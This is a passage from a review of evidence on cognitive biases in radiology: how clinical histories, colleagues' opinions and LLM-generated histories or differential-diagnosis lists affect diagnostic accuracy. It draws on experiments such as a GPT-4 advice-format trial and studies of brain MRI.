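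Published experiments do not settle these disputes. In *Investigating the impact of cognitive biases in radiologists' image interpretation*, Chen and colleagues sorted the 24 publications they reviewed into satisfaction of search, availability bias, hindsight bias, framing bias and other biases. Anchoring, confirmation bias and premature closure had no category of their own. They found mixed results on the biases themselves and concluded that the remedies remain largely untested.

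The evidence on debiasing is little better in internal medicine. *Cognitive biases in internal medicine* (2023), a similar review, covers ten debiasing studies, all with weak or equivocal results. The review found little evidence directly linking biases to errors and suggests that this could explain the weak results. If a bias causes few errors, correcting it can prevent only a few.

### The two-by-two test

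Comparing responses to two versions of a case can measure biases other than framing. The versions may differ in the order of the facts or in an early suggestion, according to the 2020 review *Decision making biases in the allied health professions*. To test whether a tool reduces the bias, researchers need both versions with and without the tool, which makes four conditions.

The figures below are invented. They show the share of correct diagnoses when the request is neutral and when it suggests a wrong answer.

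| | Neutral request | Misleading request | Points lost to the misleading request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| Tool A | 85% | 65% | 20 |
| Tool B | 80% | 75% | 5 |

Tool A raised accuracy by five points in both columns, so it did not change the bias. Readers with tool B did no better on neutral requests but lost only five points when the request misled them, so tool B reduced the bias. The reduction in bias is a difference between differences, which statisticians call an interaction: (80 − 60) − (85 − 65) = 0 for tool A, and (80 − 60) − (80 − 75) = 15 for tool B.

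A study with fewer conditions would give the wrong impression. If it used only neutral requests, tool A would look useful and tool B worthless. If it used only misleading requests, both tools would appear to counteract bias, since accuracy rises from 60% to 65% with one and to 75% with the other.

The tool that reduces the bias is not always the better one to buy. If a share *p* of requests is misleading, tool A raises overall accuracy by 5 points regardless of *p*, and tool B raises it by 15 × *p* points. Tool B therefore adds only 1.5 points when one request in ten is misleading, and it adds more than tool A only when more than a third are.

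The interaction can also make a poor tool look good. If a tool were right 75% of the time whatever the request said, readers who copied it would score 75% in both columns and the bias would vanish, but they would do worse on neutral requests than readers without the tool. Researchers should therefore report all four scores. They should also count how often readers give the wrong diagnosis that the request suggested, because accuracy can fall for reasons unrelated to the bias.

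Identifying which bias a tool has reduced requires further controls. Martínez and Martínez recommend recording each clinician's diagnosis before introducing the misleading cue, and adding a condition with no cue. They also suggest tracking what information clinicians ask for, which in radiology could mean logging which parts of the record a radiologist opens. A radiologist who opens only the notes that support the first diagnosis is showing confirmation bias, which would not be visible in the final report alone.

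### How close existing experiments come

Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues ran a test of this kind in internal medicine, without AI, in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (2020). They recruited 91 trainee physicians in Brazil, and each spent two hours comparing either similar diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea or similar diseases that cause jaundice. A week later, in what they took to be a separate study, the trainees assessed a case of inflammatory bowel disease or of viral hepatitis. They then diagnosed six new cases, three that resembled inflammatory bowel disease and three that resembled viral hepatitis, but none was a case of the disease it resembled.

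Trainees who had practised on that group of diseases scored 0.40 out of 1 on cases that resembled the disease they had just seen. The other trainees scored 0.24 and gave the misleading diagnosis twice as often. On the remaining cases, the scores of 0.36 and 0.41 did not differ significantly. Mamede and colleagues conclude that the practice protected the trainees against availability bias.

The design is less clean than the invented example because every trainee practised on some diseases, and those who scored 0.41 on the neutral cases had practised on the diseases in those cases. Trainees with relevant practice scored 0.41 on neutral cases and 0.40 on misleading ones, while those without it scored 0.36 and 0.24. The loss to the bias is still smaller with practice, at 0.01 instead of 0.12, but practice also seems to have raised accuracy on the neutral cases. The lesson was also given a week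 in advance, whereas most of the proposed software would act during the reading.

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024) analyses the nearest equivalent in radiology, an experiment with 140 radiologists and 324 chest X-ray cases. In one part, 107 radiologists each read 60 cases: 15 with only AI assistance, 15 with only the patient's clinical history, 15 with both, and 15 with neither. No radiologist in this part saw the same case twice, so remembering a case could not affect the comparison.

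*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same experiment that clinical context improved the radiologists' performance on average, but AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, but most of the proposals above depend on radiologists changing their minds when the software shows them something.

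The experiment used the patients' own histories, including the reason for the examination, vital signs and laboratory results. Comparing readings with and without them measures the value of true information, not how easily a slanted request misleads a radiologist. Adding histories that give the same facts in wording that suggests the wrong diagnosis would test whether AI reduces framing bias.

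## Do clinical requests mislead radiologists, and can software supply better facts?

A radiologist can be right to change a diagnosis after reading the patient's history. Two patients with identical scans can deserve different reports if one of them was much more likely to be ill before the scan. Any test of framing bias has to separate this proper use of a history from cases where the history misleads the radiologist.

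### Why the same image can support two conclusions

If 60% of patients with a disease have a certain finding on CT, and 10% of patients without the disease have it too, the finding is six times as likely with the disease as without it. This is a likelihood ratio of 6. The chance that a patient with the finding has the disease also depends on the prior probability, which is the chance of disease before anyone looks at the scan. The table compares 1,000 patients whose histories put that prior probability at 10% with 1,000 whose histories put it at 30%.

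| | Prior probability 10% | Prior probability 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 300 |
| Of these, patients with the finding | 60 | 180 |
| Patients without the disease | 900 | 700 |
| Of these, patients with the finding | 90 | 70 |
| Chance of disease, given the finding | 60 out of 150 = 40% | 180 out of 250 = 72% |

Bayes' theorem gives the same answers in one step if we use odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by 6 gives 6 to 9, or 40%. A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7, which become 18 to 7, or 72%. A radiologist could correctly call the disease possible in the first patient and probable in the second.

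If the history is false, correct reasoning leads to the wrong answer. When a request wrongly puts a patient with a 10% probability of disease in the 30% group, the radiologist arrives at a probability of 72% instead of the correct 40%. Accurate clinical information would fix this error.

A history can also change what the radiologist sees. Suppose a patient has a 30% prior and the scan shows a doubtful version of the finding, which is twice as likely with the disease as without it. The odds become 6 to 7, or 46%. If the history makes the doubtful finding look definite, the radiologist multiplies the odds by 6 instead of 2 and gets 72%. The history has then been counted twice, once in the prior and once in the reading of the scan. Better facts would not prevent this, because it can happen even when the history is entirely true.

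The effect of wording is harder to judge because a clinician who writes "probable Crohn's disease" has examined the patient, so the phrase is some evidence and justifies some shift in the radiologist's diagnosis. The shift is bias only to the extent that it exceeds what the clinician's opinion justifies. To measure the bias, researchers would need to know how often such suspicions turn out to be right.

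A wrong or incomplete clinical history can mislead a radiologist. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* describes a 57-year-old woman whose gynaecologist had diagnosed an ovarian tumour. MRI showed a mass closely connected to the small intestine and supplied by the bowel's blood vessels, but the radiologist accepted the gynaecologist's diagnosis, and the tumour turned out to be in the small intestine. In another case, the radiologist mistook an abnormal area in the jawbone of a man treated with radiotherapy for throat cancer for a metastasis. The history didn't mention that his gums were often swollen and improved with anti-inflammatory treatment. He had radiation damage and infection of the bone.

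### Experiments that changed the history

Most studies compare readings with and without a true history, and most find that radiologists perform better with one. Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?* summarises a review by Yapp and colleagues, who also describe the history as setting the prior probability. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, 15 found better performance with the history, six found no significant change and one found a decline. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar conclusion from 20 studies, as did a 2004 review by Loy and Irwig.

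How much a clinical history helps depends on what it contains. In one experiment that Castillo and colleagues describe, eight readers of 109 X-rays raised their mean ROC area from 0.75 to 0.84 when they had the request and the patient's chart. In another, seven readers looking for subtle fractures and dislocations were right 72% of the time with a description such as "injured hand" and 80% of the time when they knew exactly where the symptoms were. But five readers of 247 chest X-rays did no better with a general history.

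Experience may also affect how much clinical information helps a reader. *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* found that a resident gained more from the information than experienced readers did, though the study included only one resident and two experienced radiologists.

These studies are of moderate quality, with a median score of 4 out of 9 on the checklist Castillo and colleagues used. Only one had a control group. In most, the same readers saw the same images twice, usually first without the history and then with it, so practice or memory could explain some of the gain.

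To detect bias, an experiment has to give radiologists histories that are false or that carry no information about the image. Babcook and colleagues did this in a 1993 experiment that Castillo and colleagues include. Four radiologists read 50 doubtful chest X-rays of children, some with bronchiolitis (an infection of the small airways) and some normal. They read each film twice, once with a history that fitted it and once with one that did not. On the normal films, a history suggesting bronchiolitis led them to report more of its features, an increase of about 25 to 50%. On the films showing bronchiolitis, the history made no significant difference. Because the radiologists were reporting signs as well as a diagnosis, this looks like the double counting in the Bayes example.

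In an older experiment from the same review, suggestive clinical histories helped readers find abnormalities but also led to false alarms. Doubilet and Herman (1981) used seven chest X-ray cases containing a total of eight subtle abnormalities. Readers found 38% of the abnormalities with an unrelated history and 84% with a suggestive one. They also raised nine false alarms, all for findings the history had suggested.

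Expecting more disease can by itself cause false alarms. In *Increasing prevalence expectation in thoracic radiology leads to overcall*, Littlefair, Mello-Thoms and colleagues asked radiologists to search chest X-rays for lung nodules and varied the accompanying history. Half the readers in each group began with a different history to guard against practice effects. Specificity, the share of normal films correctly called normal, was lower when the history concerned cancer than when it concerned a visa (P = 0.02). No other difference was significant. A radiologist who expects more cancer is right to lower the decision threshold, but here the expectation was artificial, so it led to more false alarms without a detectable increase in nodules found.

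In *Reporting instructions significantly impact false positive rates when reading chest radiographs*, radiologists told to search specifically for nodules made more false-positive decisions, both on films with nodules and on films without them. They did not find significantly more real nodules.

Clinical information can also affect how radiologists read particular parts of an image. In *Outcomes Knowledge May Bias Radiological Decision-making* (2016), 12 radiologists read 40 chest images twice, first with the same general history of a cough for every patient and two weeks later with more specific information. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reports that specificity fell within the lung lobe of interest and rose outside it, while accuracy on whole cases did not change. The more specific information seems to have shifted the readers' suspicion toward that lobe and away from the rest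 of the lungs.

The most direct test is *Effect of Clinical Information on Brain CT Scan Interpretation* (Zhianpour and Janghorbani, 2003). Three radiologists in Iran read the same 100 brain scans in three rounds, at least a month apart, with no history in the first round, the true history in the second and a false one in the third. They believed the study was about how consistent readers are. Of the 300 readings in each round, 180 were correct without a history, 267 with the true one and 108 with the false one.

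However, the published totals cannot all be right. Zhianpour and Janghorbani also report that 180 readings gave the same diagnosis in all three rounds. Only 33 readings were wrong with the true history, so at least 147 of those 180 must have been correct in every round, yet the reported total for the false-history round is only 108 correct readings. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, because all three radiologists did better with true histories and worse with false ones. Practice cannot explain the decline, since the false histories came last.

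Real requests also contain mistakes. Leslie, Jones and Goddard (2000), another study in Castillo and colleagues' review, had radiologists report 50 CT scans knowing only the patient's name, age and sex, and then again with the actual request. The request made the report more accurate in ten cases. It was wrong in five cases, and three of those reports became less accurate. Five cases are too few to estimate how often wrong requests mislead radiologists, but they suggest that it happens in ordinary practice.

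Most of these experiments tested whether a history makes radiologists report too much. Brady worried instead that a harmless explanation would lead the radiologist to discount a cancer in the patient with suspected Crohn's disease. Zhianpour and Janghorbani's false histories come closest to testing that, but their numbers are the least dependable. Doctors who order tests do seem to drop diagnoses that the wording of a case does not suggest. In *Framing of clinical information affects physicians' diagnostic accuracy*, all the clinicians considered a blood clot in the lung when the presentation of one case pointed towards it, compared with half when it did not.

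### Whether to read the image first

According to *Chest radiograph interpretation*, many radiologists prefer to look at an X-ray before they know why the clinician requested it. Busby and colleagues recommend doing this, as do Zhianpour and Janghorbani.

Only one of the 20 studies in Castillo and colleagues' review tested whether it matters when readers see the history, and its result counts against the advice to look at the image first. Nine readers interpreted 64 chest and abdominal X-rays of children. Their ROC area was 0.745 when they read the history before the image, 0.693 when they read it afterwards and 0.675 when they had no history. The last two figures did not differ significantly. The history seems to have helped mainly by guiding the search, because if it only supplied a prior probability, it should have helped about as much after the image as before it.

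The same guidance probably produced the false signs of bronchiolitis in Babcook's experiment, so reading the image first would reduce both the benefit and the harm. When most requests are true and the abnormalities are subtle, the advice to read the image first probably does more harm than good. Looking at the image, reading the history and then looking again might recover the lost benefit, but the timing experiment does not show whether it does. The advice is also hard to follow in full, because radiologists often need the request to choose how to scan the patient.

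Improving the history avoids this trade-off, at least for errors that come from false or missing facts.

### What requests leave out

In *Assessing Completeness of Clinical Histories Accompanying Imaging Orders*, a Stanford team led by Larson (2025) adapted a large language model to check requests for emergency scans and X-rays for five elements. Of 48,942 requests, only 26.2% contained all five.

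| Element | Share of requests that included it |
|---|---|
| What the symptom or injury is | 91.5% |
| Where it is | 78.5% |
| What the clinician is concerned about | 68.0% |
| Relevant past medical history | 49.8% |
| When it began | 48.5% |

The "where" and "past medical history" figures include requests for which the element did not apply. All the requests came from one hospital, whose order form prompted clinicians for most of these elements, so other hospitals may do worse.

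Facts missing from a request are often in the patient's record. In a study that Castillo and colleagues review, four readers compared 315 requests for MRI or CT with the clinicians' notes. They judged that an incomplete or inaccurate request could have affected the interpretation in 135 cases, or 43%. Kim and Mansfield attributed only 2% of the errors they studied to the history, but reviewers can easily overlook a fact missing from the request.

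### How software builds a history

Evidence surfacing is the use of software to find relevant facts in a patient's record and show them to the radiologist. AuntMinnie's *Zero-shot LLM pipeline could improve imaging workflows* describes a system that Karan Jani and colleagues in St. Louis built for patients with chest cancers. Twenty radiologists first chose ten facts they wanted, such as where the cancer had spread and which treatments the patient had received. The software uses each patient's record number to look up the relevant entries in the hospital database. An LLM then uses those entries to fill in a fixed form, which the radiologist sees.

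This process can go wrong at several points. The search may miss the relevant entry. The LLM may leave out a fact that the search found, invent one, or copy an error from a note.

Jani and colleagues tested three OpenAI models on 50 patients:

| | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the statements | 93.3% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Completeness | 62% | 66.7% | 95.5% |
| Time per summary | 12.7 seconds | 404 seconds | 221 seconds |

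Omissions were therefore much more common than false statements in two of the three models. GPT-5-mini's 95.5% is probably too high, because the researchers based their standard for a complete summary on that model's own output. Missing facts are also harder for a radiologist to catch than false ones, which at least appear on the screen. Larson's team also found that their model sometimes made up information when given only instructions. Its results became most consistent once they added worked examples.

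OpenAI and other developers have since released stronger models, which probably omit less. A better model would still miss any note that the search didn't retrieve.

### What the tests have measured

RSNA's *LLMs Improve Clinical Histories for Radiologists* reports on a study by Rajesh Bhayana and colleagues at a Canadian cancer centre, in which GPT-4 wrote clinical histories for 200 patients who had CT scans. GPT-4 extracted the chosen facts almost perfectly, and its histories included the primary cancer and earlier surgery more often than the original requests did. Radiologists strongly preferred its histories for interpreting scans. They had no significant preference for choosing how to scan the patient, and Bhayana suggests that shorter histories may work better for that task.

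RSNA's article also says that such histories improve radiologists' accuracy, but the study it describes measured how well the model extracted facts and which version radiologists preferred, not how accurately they made diagnoses.

Serapio, Chen and colleagues, in *Radiologically Relevant Clinical History Summarization with Large Language Models* (2026), ran a larger comparison in which 20 radiologists scored and ranked histories for 241 examinations, written by the referring clinician, a radiologist or one of two LLMs. Histories by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet received the top score for comprehensiveness in 37% of ratings, compared with 7% for the referring clinicians' histories, according to AuntMinnie's *Can LLMs fill the communication gap with referring clinicians?* For factual accuracy the shares were 68% and 50%. The radiologists ranked Claude's version as the most useful for interpretation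 45% of the time, more often than any other.

Comprehensiveness had the most influence on the overall ranking in 66% of ratings. Radiologists may well be right to want more facts, but a fuller history could also contain more of the kind of suggestions that produced false alarms in the X-ray experiments.

The histories in Serapio and colleagues' study could carry framing bias from the clinician's request. AuntMinnie reports that each model received the original request along with the patient's ten most recent notes. If the request says "probable Crohn's disease" and none of the ten notes mentions a biopsy that ruled it out years ago, the model receives the suspicion but not the biopsy result.

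Neda Tavakoli, who wrote an editorial on Bhayana's study, recommends linking each extracted fact to the note it came from. A radiologist could then see, for example, that three statements about Crohn's disease all go back to one clinician's suspicion, but the links would not show which facts the software had left out.

Some researchers have proposed dropping the clinician's request and drawing the history from the record alone, which would remove one source of framing. Larson's team objects that the request contains the clinician's judgment of what is relevant and a specific question, which the record often lacks. The studies in Castillo and colleagues' review support this objection. In one, six readers described the neck arteries on every MRI scan when the clinician asked about them, and on none when the clinician did not. In another, 95% of reports on X-rays of children with feeding tubes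 gave the position of the tube's tip when the clinician asked about it, compared with 31% when the clinician did not.

*AI Chart Summaries Cut Radiologist Workloads* (Yesil, 2026) reports that LLM summaries reduced evaluation time by 17%. *LLM Generated Clinical Histories* (Lyo, 2025) set out to test whether on-call radiologists can read such histories faster than the original notes without losing accuracy. Radiologists who save time might check the record more often and so make fewer errors, but that needs its own test.

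None of these studies measured whether radiologists given an LLM-written history diagnose better, and the editorials accompanying Jani's and Serapio's studies both list diagnostic performance among the things still to be examined. The closest evidence is a study by Doshi and colleagues (2017), also included in Castillo and colleagues' review, which didn't use an LLM. Two radiologists reread 100 CT scans of patients with abdominal pain, this time with a questionnaire on which the patients had described their symptoms, earlier surgery and the site of the pain. One radiologist identified the cause in seven more cases and the other in four more. Extra facts can therefore improve diagnosis even when the radiologist already has the request, but both radiologists had seen the scans six weeks earlier. The extra facts also came directly from patients, whereas an LLM has to summarise years of notes.

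No study appears to have tested whether evidence surfacing counteracts a misleading request. The two-by-two test could measure this if both the software and the radiologist receive the misleading request. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* reports that biased wording can mislead LLMs too, so researchers should also count how often the summary repeats the false suggestion.

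## Do lists of alternative diagnoses stop radiologists from settling too early?

Nobody appears to have tested whether a list of alternative diagnoses makes radiologists reconsider one they settled on too soon. A list could help because a radiologist who accepts the first plausible diagnosis may never think of the right one. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained to produce text, can write such a list in seconds. In several experiments, people reading medical images named the right disease more often with LLM help, and the least experienced improved the most. But in the largest experiment, a list of five diagnoses helped less than a single diagnosis with written reasoning.

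Researchers have hardly studied premature closure itself in radiologists. They have done more work on anchoring and on the influence of a colleague's opinion.

### A random number presented as a colleague's opinion

The most direct experiment on anchoring in radiologists used mammograms. Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022), in *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, gave radiologists a number that a computer had picked at random and told them it was a colleague's estimate of the chance of cancer in the image they were about to see. The radiologists entered their own estimate, looked at the mammogram for up to a minute and then entered a final estimate. Half of the mammograms showed cancer.

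The opening estimates of the first 12 radiologists closely followed the random number (correlation 0.68), which was reasonable because they had nothing else to go on. But after they had seen the images, their final estimates still distinguished mammograms with cancer from the others no better than guessing (ROC area 0.46). To check whether the images were too hard, Branch and colleagues then had 15 other radiologists read some mammograms with a random number and some without. Their ROC area was 0.48 with the number and 0.71 without it.

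The effect in practice is probably much smaller, as Branch and colleagues expect. Each radiologist read only 12 mammograms, so the researchers had to pool everyone's answers to calculate the ROC areas. The task also made radiologists commit to a number before they saw the image, which ordinary reading does not require and which may have strengthened the anchor.

A colleague's estimate, like a clinician's suspicion on a request, deserved some weight, and only giving it too much weight is bias. The experiment can't measure exactly how much was too much, but no sensible degree of trust in a colleague would justify ignoring the mammogram.

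Because the number supposedly came from another radiologist, the experiment is as close to satisfaction of report as it is to anchoring.

### Second readers who can see the first decision

Breast screening allows a much larger comparison under real conditions. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and a third reader or a group settles disagreements. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. At some centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision, and at others the software hid it.

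At women's first screening, when the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader saw no reason for recall, the second reader recalled about 2.3% of women either way.

Second readers therefore seem to have followed colleagues who suspected a problem, but not colleagues who reported none. The best-known kind of case report describes the opposite. Onder and colleagues, for example, describe a lung cancer inside a scar that earlier reports had missed, and radiologists kept repeating those reports.

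Most centres either always hid the first reader's decision from the second reader or never did, so the two groups of centres may differ in other ways. First readers, who had no earlier decision to see, also recalled slightly fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% compared with 5.35%), so some of the difference in overall recall must come from the centres and not from blinding. However, Cooper and colleagues found a similar reduction in recall at the six centres that used both methods.

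Hiding the first reader's decision from the second had little visible effect on patients. The programme detected cancer in 0.88% of women when the second reader was blinded and 0.86% when not, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer in the blinded group and 20.6% in the unblinded group. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study of a programme in which nobody settled disagreements between readers. Blinded double reading found 83% of cancers in that study and unblinded reading found 76%, but blinding also led to more biopsies of harmless lesions.

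*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 sets of mammograms from north-east Scotland, where second readers could choose whether to look at the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues who had more experience than they did, which suggests deference, although the records don't show who looked. Agreement was unrelated to how many cancers a pair of readers found, and an inexperienced reader may be right to give weight to an experienced one's view.

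There is less evidence about the influence of a patient's older scans. In *Influence of Prior Imaging Information on Diagnostic Accuracy for Focal Skeletal Processes*, a retrospective study of bone lesions with a biopsy result, radiologists' accuracy did not differ significantly according to whether another type of scan had come first. Some of the groups were too small to rule out a real difference. The paper's recommendation to form an opinion before opening older scans, and to note any conflict between the two, is sensible but goes beyond that result.

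Conti and colleagues suggest that AI could limit satisfaction of report by giving an independent second reading. But their example is a case of satisfaction of search, which calls for a different tool. In it, a radiologist confirms a lesion reported on an earlier ultrasound, stops looking and misses suspicious calcifications in the other breast.

### Biases known mainly from case reports

The evidence for confirmation bias and premature closure in radiologists is almost entirely case reports, like those of the girl with the collapsed lung and the man with the misplaced feeding tube. Much of the evidence for anchoring is also case reports, and many of these cases have another plausible explanation.

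*Why we still miss breast cancers* illustrates anchoring with a 43-year-old woman whose calcifications a radiologist judged benign in 2015. In 2020 a different radiologist noticed that they had slowly increased and looked suspicious. A mastectomy revealed 4.5 cm of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer. The first judgment was wrong or became outdated, but the case doesn't show that anyone kept to it despite contrary evidence.

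*The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* describes a radiologist who measured two tumours in a patient's liver over nine scans, working through them in order, and concluded that the disease was stable. Comparing the second scan directly with the eighth showed clear growth. The review attributes the mistake to anchoring on earlier measurements, but gradual growth is easy to miss even without bias. A tumour whose diameter grows by 5% between scans looks almost unchanged each time, but after six intervals its diameter is 34% larger (1.05⁶ ≈ 1.34).

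*Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* reports a similar mistake in a 71-year-old man who had had surgery for colon cancer. The radiologist compared a small lung nodule only with the most recent previous scan and reported no change, but the nodule was a slowly growing metastasis. Comparing each scan with the earliest one would prevent this error whether or not bias contributed to it.

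### The largest test of lists

The best evidence on AI-written lists comes from a randomised experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In it, 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience each diagnosed the same 20 cases, for a total of 2,020 assessments.

The cases came from the Image Challenge, a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images. The original quiz is multiple choice, but Spitzer and colleagues asked radiologists to type their own diagnosis, as they would in practice. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work without an LLM or with one of three kinds of advice from OpenAI's GPT-4, and did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

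| Advice | Radiologists | Cases GPT-4 got right, out of 20 | Gain in accuracy over the unaided group, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – | – |
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 24 | 15 | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five diagnoses, most likely first, each with a short justification | 30 | 13 with its first choice, 16 anywhere on the list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
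| Step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis | 23 | 16 | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

The intervals for the single diagnosis and the list include zero, so either may have had no benefit. Only step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) clearly helped, outperforming the list by 9.7 points and the single diagnosis by 7.2.

The formats differed most when GPT-4 was wrong. The next table shows how often the radiologists' answers matched GPT-4's, or the first item when GPT-4 gave a list. It gives ranges because Spitzer and colleagues reported cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately.

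| Advice | Matched GPT-4 when it was right | Matched GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists with a list of alternative diagnoses gave GPT-4's wrong answer more than twice as often as those without one. This seems to be the opposite of what the list is supposed to do.

But each radiologist gave only one diagnosis per case, so a match does not prove that they followed the advice. Some might have made the same mistake alone. GPT-4's first listed diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, its single diagnosis in five and its diagnosis with reasoning in four. If the seven cases included more conditions that radiologists also tend to misdiagnose, the rate of matching errors would be high even among those who ignored the list. The researchers could check this by counting how often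 unaided radiologists gave the same wrong answers on those seven cases.

### How a list could narrow thinking

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists are less likely to think of other diagnoses when some are already named. They draw on research into fault trees, diagrams that branch into the possible causes of a problem. This research suggests that people judge a diagram more complete when it has more branches. A list of five diagnoses may therefore seem complete, so a radiologist doesn't look for a sixth.

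Suppose the list for a patient with a bowel mass contains Crohn's disease and four infections. A radiologist who might have thought of cancer without the list may instead choose the most likely of the five. This is still premature closure, but on a group of diagnoses instead of one.

This explanation can account for only some of the errors. The correct diagnosis was missing from GPT-4's list in four cases. In three others it was second, so for radiologists who chose the wrong first item, the order probably mattered more than the list's apparent completeness. Randomizing the order might reduce the influence of the first item, but it would not supply a missing diagnosis. The main analysis of wrong advice combines all seven cases, so it can't separate the two effects.

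The length of the advice probably doesn't explain why the lists did worse, since the step-by-step reasoning was almost as long. The lists averaged 209 words, the step-by-step reasoning 189, and the single diagnosis 63.

Spitzer and colleagues think written-out reasoning helps because radiologists can check it and reject GPT-4's mistakes. Two of their results fit this explanation poorly. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its reasoning was flawed, radiologists agreed with the diagnosis 94.0% of the time, slightly more than when the reasoning was sound (90.8%), though careful checking should have made them more doubtful. They also agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often when GPT-4 explained its reasoning step by step as when it gave only an answer. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning may instead come from GPT-4 being right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning, and from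 radiologists being more willing to accept its correct answers.

### How well the comparison holds up

GPT-4's accuracy depended on the format, so the advice compared in the experiment differed in both quality and presentation. Spitzer and colleagues tried several ways to separate the effects of the two and got different results.

One analysis adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a correct answer were still about 2.8 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the list. Another analysis kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Accuracy was then 95.8% with the list, 94.0% with the reasoning, 89.6% with the single diagnosis and 77.6% without AI, so the list did at least as well as the reasoning. Scores this high suggest that GPT-4 got most of these cases right, and the format of correct advice may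 not matter much. The restriction also removes every case in which asking for a list made GPT-4 answer worse, which is a real drawback of that format.

The paper reports that, after adjusting for the radiologists' experience, specialty and computer skills, the reasoning group led the unaided group by 15.1 points. Its 3.9-point lead over the list group was no longer statistically significant (interval −3.9 to 11.7).

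The paper may have mislabeled these figures. It gives the same 7.0-point difference, with the same interval, for both the comparison with the unaided group and the comparison with the single diagnosis. If reasoning were 15.1 points ahead of the unaided group and only 3.9 ahead of the list, the list would be 11.2 points ahead of the unaided group, far more than the 2.5 before adjustment. More likely, 3.9 is the list's lead over the unaided group, which would still put reasoning about 11 points ahead of the list.

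In a further analysis that adjusted for the time radiologists took, the length of the advice and the length of their answers, the list group did 4.8 points worse than radiologists without AI. This is weak evidence that lists do harm, because the format largely determines how long the advice is, so adjusting for length removes part of the effect the experiment was designed to measure.

The cases also differ from ordinary work. A quiz editor had already chosen the one or two images that mattered, so radiologists did not have to search a whole scan. Quizzes favour instructive diseases, and these included a brain disorder caused by manganese poisoning. A list of unusual diagnoses is probably more useful in a quiz than in a normal shift, when most patients have common conditions or nothing wrong.

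The GPT-4 version dates from early 2024, and developers have since released much more capable models. Spitzer and colleagues think lists could be more suitable with a more accurate model, because the first item would rarely be wrong. They found that radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, so a hospital could not identify the best one by asking its staff.

### Lists for difficult brain scans

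Spitzer and colleagues compared formats of advice. Three studies of brain MRI, where long lists of possible diagnoses are normal, mainly tested whether LLM suggestions help at all.

Kim, Wihl and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis*, gave six radiology residents 40 difficult brain MRI scans with arrows marking the abnormality. The residents averaged about six months' experience with such scans. Each used ordinary internet search for half the cases and Perplexity, a search engine running on GPT-4, for the other half, then named the three most likely diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was among the three in 61.4% of cases with Perplexity and 46.5% with ordinary search. The residents took about seven minutes per case either way and were no more confident with Perplexity.

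Kim and colleagues then checked the LLM's logs and found that its answers included the correct diagnosis in 73 of 113 cases. The residents left it out of their three diagnoses in 13 of these 73 cases (18%). In ten other cases they found the correct diagnosis even though the LLM had not suggested it, probably by searching further. The LLM mentioned an average of 7.6 diagnoses per case, so the residents still had to judge which ones fitted the images.

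The LLM based its suggestions on descriptions that the residents wrote. One resident called the position of an unusual tumour "juxtacortical" (next to the brain's outer layer), a word that the LLM strongly associated with multiple sclerosis. Others left out the patient's age or a distinctive feature of the lesion and got misleading or vague suggestions. A list based on a reader's own description can therefore repeat the reader's mistakes, and the tool that Lee and colleagues proposed has the same weakness. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) found in *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis* that a ten-minute tutorial on using an LLM improved residents' performance, which suggests that some of these problems are avoidable.

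Severin Schramm and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich examined the effect of experience, according to AuntMinnieEurope. Twelve readers first described each of 40 brain scans and gave three diagnoses. GPT-4.1 then suggested diagnoses based on each reader's description, and the reader could revise their answer.

*Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists' Diagnostic Performance* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2026) used a similar sequence with 127 laboratory-confirmed brain tumours. Two board-certified neuroradiologists and three trainees listed up to three diagnoses, saw three from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could then change their answers. The table shows how often the readers' lists included the correct diagnosis.

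| Readers | Before the LLM's list | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Schramm: neurology and neurosurgery residents | 43.2% | 62.6% |
| Schramm: radiology residents | 59.6% | 74.4% |
| Schramm: neuroradiologists | 83.1% | 87.5% |
| Song: trainee radiologists | 62.5% | 81.1% |
| Song: board-certified neuroradiologists | 80.7% | 90.2% |

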